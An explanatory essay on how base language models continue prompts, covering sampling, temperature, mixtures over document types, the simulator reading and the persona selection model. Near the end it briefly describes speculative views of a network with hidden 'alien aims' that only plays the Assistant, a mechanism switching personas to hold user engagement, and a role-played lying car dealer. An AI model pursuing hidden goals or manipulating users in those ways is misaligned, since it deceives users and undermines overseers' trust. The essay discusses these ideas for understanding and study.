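# How base language models fill the gaps in a prompt

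## What is a base model, and what counts as a gap in a prompt?

A base model is a large language model trained only to predict how a document continues from its beginning. Its developers train it on web pages, books, code and forum threads, without the further training that makes a chat assistant. If someone types in a request, the model continues it as if it were the beginning of a document. The continuation is often a good answer, but it can also be a second request or a page from a homework site. Requests leave a lot unsaid, and the continuation has to fill in at least some of it.

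### Predicting one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are one token each. Words in other languages are split more, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*. For any string of tokens, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words, in which the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

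Training pushes these probabilities toward what real documents contain. At each position in a training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82, and if it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. The training program averages the loss over long stretches of text and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average. The loss doesn't measure whether a text would satisfy a reader, so the model is trained to predict a quiz printed without its answers just as it is trained to predict one printed with them.

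To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the string, runs the model again on the longer string, and repeats until the model produces an end-of-text token or the program reaches a length limit. Write x for the prompt and c₁, c₂, …, cₘ for the tokens of a continuation. By the chain rule of probability, the whole continuation has the probability

P(c₁ … cₘ | x) = P(c₁ | x) × P(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × P(cₘ | x, c₁ … cₘ₋₁)

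In the textbook example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so "all the" has probability of about 0.34. Each chosen token becomes part of the context that determines the probabilities of all later tokens. If a letter has begun as a complaint, the model therefore predicts the rest of it as the continuation of a complaint.

The program still needs a way to pick a token from the probabilities. Taking the most probable token every time gives the same text on every run, and the text tends to be generic and repetitive. Drawing tokens in proportion to their probabilities gives more varied text, but it sometimes picks odd tokens from the many improbable ones. Most systems adjust the probabilities with a temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin calculate the effect on the four words.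 The probability of "all" is 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5, and 0.95 at 0.1. At temperature 10 it falls to 0.27, and the four words are almost equally likely. A model that fills a gap in many ways at temperature 1 can fill it the same way nearly every time at 0.1, so a single output doesn't show how much the model's answers would vary.

### Base models and post-trained models

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, use "base model" only for a model that has had no training after pretraining. Post-training can add several stages, which Jurafsky and Martin describe in order. In instruction tuning, developers continue next-token training on pairs of instructions and responses, but compute the loss only on the responses. In preference alignment, they make the model more likely to produce whichever of two candidate responses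 people, or another model, preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they reward correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The familiar chat assistants have all been post-trained.

Two outputs from early work on GPT models, which Jurafsky and Martin credit to OpenAI publications of 2022, show why developers trained base models to follow instructions. Given "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences", a base model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Given "Translate to French: The small dog", it produced "The small dog crossed the road." Those models are now old, but the reason for the outputs has not changed: a list of similar tasks and an English sentence about a dog are both ordinary pieces of text.

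Outsiders can study a fair number of base models today, though not the ones behind the best-known assistants. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so the public knows about the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 only through what the company publishes. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, covers 41 selected base-model entries from 17 families. For 27 of them, the developers release the weights and limited other material. For the other 14, they also provide substantial training code and data, or information that helps others reproduce the work. Not every open release includes a base model. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in many sizes, but only some of them had a base model, according to Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models.

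For questions about intent, the most useful releases include a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage of training, because researchers can then see when a behaviour first appears. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus families, with their post-trained versions. For the OLMo and Apertus models, it tracks the change stage by stage. OLMo 3 7B is especially useful because three lines of post-training start from the same base model, and one of them applies reinforcement learning without instruction tuning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also lists a base model of 70 billion parameters, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) releases a 16-billion-parameter model at every major stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

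A model labelled "base" may already have been trained on instructions and answers, because developers often mix them into the last part of pretraining. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* describes the second and third phases as the usual place for them. The American developer Arcee AI has published two base checkpoints, with and without such data, from one run of a 400-billion-parameter model. *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* stops at 10 trillion tokens, before any instruction data, while the checkpoint that the company calls Base went on to 17 trillion. Arcee AI's release post, *Trinity Large*, describes the earlier one as "what many would consider a true base model". So when a current base model follows an instruction, it may be continuing the kind of instruction-and-answer text it was trained on late in pretraining. That is still next-token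 prediction, but it is weaker evidence of what a model can learn from ordinary web text alone.

### A note about the heating

A tenant types "Write a note to my landlord about the heating" into a base model. The heating had failed and the tenant wants to thank the landlord for repairing it, but none of that is in the prompt.

The prompt leaves open what kind of document this is. The line could be an exercise on a worksheet for people learning English, in which case another exercise may well follow. It could be the title of a forum thread, followed by a post explaining the situation. It could be a user's turn in a chat transcript, where one would expect a note to follow. The prompt also leaves open what the note should say. A note about the heating might complain that the radiators are cold, ask when the engineer is coming, or thank the landlord for a quick repair. It also needs a name and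 a tone, which the prompt doesn't supply.

A model can fill one of these gaps correctly and the other wrongly. A polite, well-organised letter demanding a repair is the right type of document with the wrong message. A forum post that begins "He fixed it within a day and I'd like to thank him properly, any ideas?" matches what the tenant meant but isn't a note. If the tenant adds "to thank him for the repair", that closes much of the gap in content but leaves the document type about as uncertain as before, since worksheets also contain quite specific exercises.

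The tenant is the requester, the real person who typed the prompt and wants something from it. The implied author is the writer the words suggest, who may be someone else. For the bare line above, that could be a tenant with cold radiators or a teacher who is setting an exercise and has no landlord in mind. A base model receives only the text, so anything it infers about the writer is about the implied author. Those inferences apply to the requester only to the extent that the text reveals who the requester is and what they want.

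### Two rules for filling a gap

One way to fill a gap is to continue with what probably comes next in a document that starts like the prompt. This document rule draws the continuation c from P(c | x), in the notation above. A good secretary would instead follow a requester rule and write what the person asking most likely wants. The requester rule uses the probability, given the prompt, that the requester wants some outcome w, and a measure of how well c would serve someone who wants w. For each c, the secretary multiplies the two, sums over every w worth considering, and picks the c with the highest total. Pretraining supplies a model of P(c | x) but no measure of how well a text serves anybody.

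The rules produce the same output wherever documents usually contain what the person asking would want. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, gives the example of a prompt that ends "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:". On pages with that layout the right answer normally comes next, so "Paris" is both the likely continuation and the one the person wants. An observer cannot tell from the output which rule produced it.

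The two rules give different results for the prompt "List three causes of World War I." The University of New Mexico's teaching page *How language models are trained* (2026) shows the output for this prompt from Ministral-3-8B-Base, a base model that the French company Mistral AI released in December 2025. The output reads like part of a homework-help site: a username, a date in November 2013, a heading for one answer, the words "Add Yours", and a second username. It is quite believable as a document, since people do post such questions on such sites, but it gives no cause of the war, so it is useless to a student who wants three. The page used a temperature of 0.1 and prompts chosen to bring out particular behaviours, so the example shows that the two rules can give different results on a current base model, but not how often they do.

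Raschka explains that pretraining applies no dedicated penalty when a model ignores a constraint. If a user asks for a single data field under an exact name, with no other text, the training data may contain many examples of that format. But it also contains many pages where a similar request is followed by discussion, a partial answer or nothing, and these are legitimate continuations too.

The document rule explains only part of what goes wrong in the landlord example. A secretary following the requester rule would write the tenant a note instead of a worksheet. But with only that one line to go on, the secretary might also guess at a complaint, if most people who write to a landlord about heating have one. The prompt doesn't mention the tenant's gratitude, so the secretary couldn't infer it under any rule. The secretary could instead ask "What about the heating?" This can be the better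 response under the requester rule, because a short question is less trouble for the tenant than a wrong letter, even though few documents of the relevant kind would continue that way.

### Three claims about intent

Three claims are easy to confuse when a base model produces a fitting letter. They range from a modest claim about the output to a much stronger one about the model, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

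**The continuation varies with a writer's intent.** Adding "to thank him for the repair" to the tenant's prompt should make the letters grateful. Anyone can test this by changing what a prompt reveals about its writer and comparing the outputs, but very crude programs can pass the test. An n-gram model, which only counts how often words appear in particular orders, can give "you" a high probability after "thank" without any state that represents gratitude.

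**The model represents that intent internally.** This means that the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text, contain a state that stands for "this writer wants to give thanks", and that this state persists when the wording changes. Researchers have to look inside the network to establish this, because comparing outputs isn't enough. They can use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property out of the activations, and then intervene on the activations to test whether the rest of the network uses that property. Marks and colleagues present a short story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. They argue that writing this requires a model of what Linda, David and the story's implicit author believe and want.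 The inference is reasonable, but a story is still an output, and they turn to interpretability studies for evidence of what happens inside the network.

**The model acts to satisfy the intent.** This claim does not follow from the model's representing the intent. In the same story, the base model may represent Linda's wish for the job, but the story goes on to spoil her chances. A model can use a representation of what somebody wants to predict that they will not get it, and a good model of fiction has to do so often. To support the claim about satisfaction, an experiment has to specify whose intent is at stake, the requester's or the implied author's, and show that the output follows the wanted continuation in cases where it differs from the likely one. "Paris" is not evidence of this, and neither is a warm letter to the landlord if the prompt had already made a warm letter the most likely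 continuation.

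## How does a base model settle what a prompt leaves open?

When the tenant types "Write a note to my landlord about the heating", the model has no step that determines whether the line comes from a worksheet, a forum or a chat transcript. Yet after a sentence or two, its continuation usually reads like one particular kind of document. A short formula from probability theory explains how this can happen.

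### Averaging over document types

Write t for a document type and, as before, x for the prompt and c for a continuation. Then

P(c | x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × P(c | x, t)

The sum runs over all the types. P(t | x) is the probability that a document beginning with the prompt is of type t, and P(c | x, t) is the probability that c comes next in a document of that type. Statisticians call this a mixture. The type is a hidden variable, because it affects the text without having to be stated in it.

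The hidden variable can also be something about the writer. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula above, with an integral in place of the sum, for the next turn in a conversation. Its hidden variable is the speaker's state, which includes emotions, beliefs and goals. A full account of the tenant's prompt would need both variables, since a worksheet can come from a strict teacher or a funny one.

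The formula describes an ideal predictor, whose probabilities match the frequencies in the kind of text it learned from. The formula always holds for such a predictor, however the documents are sorted, as long as each document belongs to exactly one type. Kang and colleagues argue from the training loss that a real model's probabilities should approach those of human writing, given enough representative data and training that runs to convergence. No real training run fully meets these conditions. Even a model with perfect probabilities need not contain a list of document types and their weights, because a network could compute the same probabilities in some other way.

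Kang and colleagues also measured how close real models come, by comparing seven base models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with their post-trained versions. Each model wrote the next human turn in conversations from five collections, eight times per conversation. If a model has learned how people write, real human turns should be about as predictable to it as its own output. This was nearly true for the base models, but for the post-trained models, their own text was very predictable and human text much less so. The base models also scored 0.95 to 0.97 on MAUVE, a measure of how much two sets of texts overlap, where 1 means statistically indistinguishable. This is good evidence that the overall mix of outputs is about right. But MAUVE pools texts from many conversations, so a high score doesn't show that a model divides its probability correctly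 among the readings of any single prompt.

### The tenant's prompt in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose four types of document could begin with the tenant's line: a worksheet, a forum post, a chat transcript, or a task list, where the next line is usually another task.

| Document type | Probability given the prompt | Chance that a note follows | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
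| Task list | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Worksheet | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Forum post | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.080 |
| Chat transcript | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.195 |

The model writes a note about one time in five. The rest of the time, the tenant gets something else, such as a second chore. The chat transcript is the least likely type of text, but it accounts for almost half of those notes, because a note nearly always follows there. The model is capable of writing a note, and would do so 95 times out of 100 if it were certain that the text was a chat transcript.

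Now suppose that the tenant adds a reply marker on the next line, such as a label with the name of an assistant and a colon. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each type. One multiplies the old probability by the chance that a document of that type would have the marker at this point, then divides by the sum of these products over all types:

P(t | x, m) = P(t | x) × P(m | x, t) / Σₛ P(s | x) × P(m | x, s)

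Here m is the marker, and s runs over the same types as t.

| Document type | Before the marker | Chance of the marker | Product | After the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task list | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Worksheet | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Forum post | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.19 |
| Chat transcript | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.75 |
| Total | | | 0.107 | |

The chat transcript goes from the least likely type to by far the most likely. If the chance of a note within each type stays the same, the total chance of a note rises from 0.195 to about 0.79. That assumption is a simplification, because a reply label in a forum thread would also make it more likely that the thread had reached the reply. Prompt writers use this effect when they build scaffolds, and some researchers describe learning from solved examples as the same kind of update.

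The tenant wants a note that thanks the landlord. If one note in ten does so, the chance of the wanted note is only about 0.08, even with the marker in place, because the marker is evidence about the type of document and gives almost no information about the state of the radiators. Suppose the tenant had instead added "to thank him for the repair", that this left the type of document as uncertain as before, and that nine in ten of the resulting notes gave thanks. The chance of the wanted note would then be about 0.18. With both additions it is about 0.71. The chances for the two gaps multiply, so work on one gap soon stops helping much while the other stays open.

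### How sampling commits the text

A token the program has just picked affects the rest of the text in the same way as the tenant's marker. Suppose the model has only the bare line, and the next line it generates begins with another "Write". Say this happens with probability 0.3 in task lists and worksheets, 0.01 in forum posts and 0.001 in chat transcripts. By Bayes' rule, the task list and the worksheet now have a combined probability of 0.99. The program may have drawn "Write" by chance from several reasonable tokens, but a base model has no separate channel for what the tenant typed, so once the token is in the context, it is evidence about the document like any other.

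For an ideal predictor, generating text this way gives the same distribution as the simpler procedure of drawing a document type from the four probabilities and then writing a document of that type. Kang and colleagues describe their mixture as choosing a possible speaker and then generating what that speaker would say. Because the two procedures can't be told apart by their outputs, a single continuation can look as if the model had a definite reading of the prompt from the start, even though the reading only became definite as the text grew.

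If the tenant runs the bare prompt a thousand times at temperature 1, about 195 of the continuations will contain a note and about 20 will contain a thank-you note. Each continuation may be coherent, but they contradict each other about what the prompt was. Kang and colleagues point out that the same thing happens when experimenters ask a model to speak as a person with a few given demographic traits. Two independent runs are likely to disagree about traits that the description didn't mention. They argue that this is not an error by the model, because a short description fits many people and each run has "forked" into a different group of them. An experimenter who wants the second run to keep a trait from the first has to add it to the prompt, because nothing else carries it over.

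Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how far the options narrow as a text grows. Their measure, the branching factor, is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. They average the entropy of the next-token distribution over the length of the output, then exponentiate it, so a model that always chose evenly among 12 tokens would have a branching factor of 12. They sampled 50 outputs per prompt from base and post-trained models of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and the branching factor usually fell as the output got longer. Overall, the base models had two to five times the branching factor of the post-trained ones. The difference could be much larger at the start of an output, for example 12 for a base model and 1.2 for a post-trained one.

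Yang and colleagues tested whether the branching factor falls because of the tasks, since the end of an answer may leave less to decide than its beginning. They replaced the text before a given point and concluded that the decline comes largely from the model's conditioning on its own output and depends little on the task. When they inserted unexpected text, the branching factor rose again. They report similar patterns in the OLMo 2 and Qwen families. These results fit the account of commitment given above but don't test it directly, because the branching factor counts options for the next token, and a model halfway through a stock phrase has few options whether or not the type of document is settled.

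Some tokens constrain what follows much more than others. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call these forking tokens. They give the example of a story that begins "Billy woke up in a", where the next word might be "hotel" or "spaceship". To find forking tokens, they generated one answer to a question, went back to each position, substituted each sufficiently probable alternative token, generated a batch of new endings from there, and compared the final answers. In one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token, after which nearly all endings gave the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forking tokens were as minor as punctuation marks.

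Bigelow and colleagues suggest that unexpected forks like these could mean that a model doesn't plan the outcome in advance and in effect settles it token by token. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they don't present as a base model. Base models also generate text one token at a time, so they can fork in the same way, but the results don't show how often they do.

A base model can also stray from what it has already settled on. Kang and colleagues report that base models sometimes drift away from the conversation they are continuing, and that over a long context they may lose track of what the speaker was trying to do. To address this, they have the base model write several candidate turns and a post-trained model pick one without changing it. This keeps the base model's variety while filtering out turns that don't fit.

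### What temperature changes

Temperature acts on tokens rather than document types, so its effect on a gap can be hard to predict. Suppose each of the four types in the tenant's example always continues the prompt with its own distinct first token. Given only the bare prompt, these tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives about 0.74, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.03. If nothing after the first token changes, the chance of a note falls from 0.195 to about 0.10. At temperature 0.1, the model starts a task list more than 999 times out of 1,000, and the chance of a note is 0.02.

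People often lower the temperature to make a model more reliable, but with the bare prompt this makes the model more likely to write the wrong document. Lowering the temperature helps when the prompt includes the reply marker, because the chat transcript is then the most likely type. A temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of a note from 0.79 to about 0.91. Raising the temperature to 2 with the bare prompt would also give more notes, about 27 in 100, because it makes the four types more equally likely. But the higher temperature also applies to every later token, so more of those notes would contain odd words.

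Real document types can open with many different tokens, so the most probable next token may not belong to the most probable reading of the prompt. Suppose task lists continue with any of ten equally likely verbs, each with a probability of 0.05, and worksheets and forum posts have similarly varied openings. If chat transcripts always continue with the same label, that label has a probability of 0.1 and is the most probable single token. At a temperature close to zero, the model would write a chat transcript every time, even though it is the least likely of the four types.

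Many programs also discard improbable tokens before they pick the next token. Yang and colleagues used a common method, top-p sampling, with p set to 0.9. The program keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.9, drops the rest, and rescales what remains. If each type again has a single opening token, the probabilities of the task list, worksheet and forum post add up to 0.9, so the program drops the chat transcript. The chance of a note falls to about 0.11. Developers use this cutoff to get rid of odd tokens, but it can also remove a reading that only a minority of documents support.

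### Everyone who might have written the prompt

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argue that when GPT-3, the base model OpenAI introduced in 2020, is given a prompt, it produces "the distribution over the ways any person could continue that prompt", and not the continuation of a single person, as users tend to imagine. An ambiguous prompt can therefore get continuations that contradict each other, as if different people in different situations had written them. In the landlord example, the implied author changes from one continuation to the next, and the next-token probabilities combine all the possible authors.

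Reynolds and McDonell's main example is a prompt that begins "Translate French to English:" and continues on the same line with a French sentence that starts "Mon corps est un transformateur de soi". A bilingual person would see at once that they should translate the sentence. According to Reynolds and McDonell, the model's most common failure is to add another sentence in French. This is a sensible continuation, since a passage for translation often has more than one sentence and nothing in the prompt marks where this one ends.

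They repair the prompt in steps, each of which makes some unwanted continuation less likely:

- A line break after the French sentence makes an English translation more likely to come next, but the passage could still have a second line.
- Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English" says that there is only one sentence.
- Quotation marks around the sentence show where it ends, although the passage might itself contain quoted dialogue.
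- The most reliable option is a layout in which the word "French" and a colon precede the French sentence and the word "English" and a colon come on the next line, because hardly anything except a translation can follow.

The general advice is to write a prompt that is consistent with the wanted continuation and inconsistent with unwanted ones. In terms of the mixture, the wanted text has to be likely under one reading, and the other readings have to lose most of their probability. Reynolds and McDonell give a second example, in which a user asks GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out any mistakes. They warn that the result may be a comic dialogue in which one speaker keeps telling the other that he is wrong and gets more and more exasperated. Every instruction fits that dialogue, and the prompt doesn't rule out comedy.

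Reynolds and McDonell don't report how often each step of the repair works, so the order of the steps rests on their experience with the model. They did compare the final layout with the instruction-style prompt from OpenAI's original tests, on French-to-English translation without solved examples. The larger of their two GPT-3 models scored 18.7 with OpenAI's prompt and 33.3 with the two labels on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The model's knowledge of French was the same in both cases. When it failed under OpenAI's prompt, it often hadn't tried to translate. It had written more French, or a row of blanks or underscores "as if the answer was to be filled in by a student". An average score mixes such cases with poor translations, so they recommend reporting results both with and without the outputs that don't attempt the task.

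### What follows a bare question

Two years later, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington described similar behaviour in other base models. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, list four things that such models do when a user gives them a question or an instruction:

1. They repeat the question.
2. They add further questions.
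3. They add context related to the question.
4. They answer, but not in a way that people like, for instance incoherently or unhelpfully.

Lin and colleagues say this is to be expected, since nobody had trained these models to respond to queries. They don't say how common each behavior is. Three of the four are easy to match with real documents. Exam papers and lists of frequently asked questions contain one question after another. A forum post often asks something in the title and then explains the background. The poor answer shows that a model can get the document type right and still answer badly, because the web also contains many answers from people who write badly or don't know much. Repetition is harder to explain. Some pages print a question twice, once as a heading and once in the text, but language models also tend to repeat themselves when the program always takes the most probable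 token, so a repeated question may have nothing to do with how the model interprets the prompt.

How likely a base model is to answer a question depends on its training text, so it varies a good deal between models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 competition mathematics questions from the MATH dataset, with no surrounding text. Another language model classified each output as an attempt at an answer, right or wrong, or just a continuation of the text. The Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, which is why Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model". The DeepSeek and Llama models answered more often when the prompt presented the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant.

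Liu and colleagues point out that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math used question-and-answer pairs from a chat model's data during pretraining. They suspect that the model saw each question joined directly to its answer, which could explain the Qwen result, though they inferred the form of the training data from how the models behave. If they are right, a bare mathematics question in Qwen's training text was usually followed by its answer, so the document rule itself leads to an answer. Even if they are wrong, the habits on Lin's list are not fixed properties of base models.

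### When the missing text is in the prompt

Sometimes a prompt refers to text it doesn't include. Barnes, in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, shows a prompt that introduces a blog post about large language models and gives its title, "The Future Of NLP", but omits the post itself and goes straight to questions about it. The first question is what the post says about the history of the field. The model answered anyway, writing that the post mentions how rapidly the field has evolved over the past few decades and lists machine translation, question answering and summarization among the applications.

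Barnes thinks a base model describes a blog post missing from its prompt partly because it has seen documents with missing text. The text may have been in an image, or a program may have removed it while preparing the training data, leaving the questions and answers. Those answers refer to the missing text as if it were there. Documents in which someone asks about a missing post and is told it isn't there are presumably much rarer. A model that predicts documents will therefore describe the post, even though a real requester would want to know that they had forgotten to paste it in.

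Barnes doesn't say which model she used or whether it was a base model or a post-trained one, so the example isn't evidence about base models in particular. Her explanation is also a conjecture about the training data. One commenter on her post agrees with much of it and puts it in terms of conditional probability. The prompt might contain the whole post, but someone might instead have left out the body, or the answer might be allowed to draw on outside knowledge. Another commenter would also have assumed they were meant to invent the content, and suggests that the prompt should have said "The following is the entire text of a blog post". Like the repair to the French sentence, this would rule out a reading that the original wording allowed.

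Barnes also argues that a model must do different things internally when it copies a quotation from earlier in the prompt and when it makes one up. A purely statistical description of the output would leave out that internal difference. If Barnes is right, further training could teach a model to tell the two apart, and made-up quotations should be easier to fix than wrong guesses about facts.

Training text can also mislead because it comes only from people who chose to write. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating*, a 2023 reply to Barnes, describes ChatGPT, a post-trained model, reviewing nonexistent films in the voices of characters known for telling the truth. Its explanation is that people who haven't seen a film rarely answer questions about it online, and hardly anyone asks about a film that was never made. A commenter objects that one could equally say ChatGPT simulates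 a skewed sample of people, those who have an answer. The mixture formula fits both descriptions, because the people who post answers determine its weights.

ChatGPT's later training also affects how it handles such questions, so the reviews don't isolate the effect of pretraining. But the same selection would apply to the tenant's note. If people mostly post letters to landlords when something has gone wrong, the letters in the training text will mostly be complaints, however many tenants are satisfied. The invented figure of one thank-you note in ten would then reflect which notes people put online, and could be far from the share of tenants who want to say thank you.

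## What does the simulator reading say, and what are its rivals?

The mixture formula describes what a base model's continuations should look like over many runs. It leaves open how to think about the model when one continuation sounds like a grateful tenant and the next like an irritated teacher. On the simulator reading, the model is a rule for continuing text, and the tenant and the teacher are characters the rule produces.

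### The rule and its characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) takes this idea from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. The idea is that the rule that continues a text is distinct from whatever appears in the text. In Conway's Game of Life, for comparison, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a fixed rule. One pattern, the glider, travels diagonally across the grid. The rule itself has no direction, and it also produces patterns that never move. A base model with its sampling loop is likewise a rule for turning a text into a slightly longer one. The tenant and the teacher belong to the text, as the glider belongs to the grid. Janus calls such characters simulacra, and other writers call them personas.

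On this view, "Does the model want to help me?" is a badly formed question. A character in one continuation may want to help the tenant and a character in another may want to cheat him, but the rule that generates both continuations has neither desire. Test scores also need careful interpretation, because a prompt that reads like a weak student's work is likely to be continued with a weak student's mistakes, though the same network may get everything right after a different prompt.

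The claim about goals, called the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model trained to predict can simulate characters with any goal, who pursue it with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. It builds on the older orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If agents with all sorts of goals are possible, and a predictor can in principle predict them, then skill at prediction doesn't tie a model to one goal. A better predictor needn't produce cleverer characters either, because an accurate continuation of a foolish letter is also foolish.

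The training text makes this plausible. It records people with incompatible aims, who often pursue them badly, and it contains many tokens unrelated to anyone's aims, such as the year in a timestamp. But the thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't establish that a particular network has learned only prediction.

On the simulator reading, the model also handles a question as text to be continued. If the tenant types "Can my landlord leave me without heating?", the model predicts what text comes next. That could be a lawyer's answer, a neighbour's wrong answer, or another tenant writing that the same thing happened to her. If documents usually give a false answer to a question, the training loss favours that answer.

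### What this means for a vague prompt

When the tenant types "Write a note to my landlord about the heating", there may be no fact about how the model interpreted the request. On the simulator reading, both the writer and the document type become definite only as the text grows.

A prompt leaves out most of the situation that produced it, so a simulation of that situation has to be incomplete. The model fills in details only where the text depends on them, and many may never become definite. For example, a model can finish a note thanking the landlord for a repair without settling whether the boiler or a radiator had failed.

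Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chat assistant to think of an object and then tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. A human player would pick an object at the start and stick to it. They argue that the assistant only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones, so each answer narrows a set of possible objects. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the assistant will sometimes name a different object that also fits every answer, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start.

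They think the same is true of characters. They suggest thinking of the model as an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part. Strictly speaking, they describe a distribution over many parts that narrows as the conversation goes on, which they call a superposition of simulacra. They take no position on whether the network explicitly represents these characters. They offer the game as an illustration and don't count how often the object changed, and they use ChatGPT, which is a post-trained model. A changed object is evidence against an early choice, but getting the same object every time wouldn't establish one, because that object could just have been much more probable than the rest.

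Shanahan and colleagues also use the regeneration trick to work out why a model says something false. Repeated runs should give answers with very different meanings if the model is making something up, but mostly the same answer if it learned a falsehood from its training text. A model playing a deceiver might also give the same answer every time, but a good deceiver adapts the lie to the listener. Their example is a dishonest car dealer who lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. Asking the same question in both conversations exposes the lie.

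The tenant can easily check for gap-filling by asking the model ten times what was wrong with the heating. If the answers vary between a boiler, a thermostat and a leaking pipe, the model is inventing the fault. He should use temperature 1, because a low temperature would hide the variation.

### From many characters to one Assistant

The idea of characters that come and go with the text fits a base model better than a chat assistant, because an assistant behaves in much the same way from one conversation to the next. The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, extends the simulator reading to cover assistants. On this account, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with.

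*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. A person who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona, as long as their values stay the same. Because these characteristics are stable, inferring them makes the rest of a speaker's text easier to predict, which is a reason to expect a model to learn to infer them. The paper still presents it as a hypothesis that pretraining teaches models to simulate personas.

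Not every character is a persona by that definition. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that many characters a model can play have no stable profile that an observer could recognise again. The tenant who exists for only one note is probably such a character. The Assistant is different because post-training gives it a privileged place.

For base models, the most useful part of Marks and colleagues' account is the comparison with an author. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 base model's story about Linda and David, the ending depends only on the implicit author's purposes. So even if a prompt makes clear what its speaker wants, the continuation depends on what an author would do with such a speaker. If a tenant's prompt reads like the opening of a comic story, the model may write a note that makes the tenant's situation worse.

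Some evidence also comes from inside networks. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes detected emotion in the activations of base models as accurately as in those of their instruction-tuned versions. It presents this as direct support for the persona selection model, since post-training seems to reuse something pretraining already built. That inference is reasonable but limited, because a probe can detect the emotional content of a passage without showing that the network assigns the emotion to a particular character.

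Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how completely their model explains an assistant's behaviour, and they describe a range of possibilities:

- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien aims of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them.
- On the "operating system" view, the network runs the simulation without any aims, and every goal belongs to a character inside it.
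- On the "router" view, the network has a simple mechanism for choosing which persona appears. It might, for instance, switch personas until the user seems engaged, although no single persona is trying to be engaging.
- On the "narrative" view, the network simulates a whole story around the Assistant, and the story may go wrong in ways the Assistant never planned.

Their doubts are mainly about post-trained models. Neural networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, without imitating human games, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona. More reinforcement learning could produce such behaviour in language models too. They generally treat base models as predictors without aims, and mention only in a footnote the extreme view that even a base model predicts text for its own ends.

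One of their examples shows that the older behaviour can survive post-training. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. The model closed a quotation mark and continued with the metadata of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code and notes, as if the request were text stored in the file. It settled on a type of document much as a base model might, and did not write the poem.

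### An agent that wants to play roles

Some people who spend a lot of time with base models think of them as agents that care only about playing roles. This would explain why the models take on new parts readily and keep them up for pages. Shanahan and colleagues reject this view for base models, writing that the simulator has no agency, beliefs or goals, and that "it is role-play all the way down". But they concede that once a system can send email or spend money, the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot".

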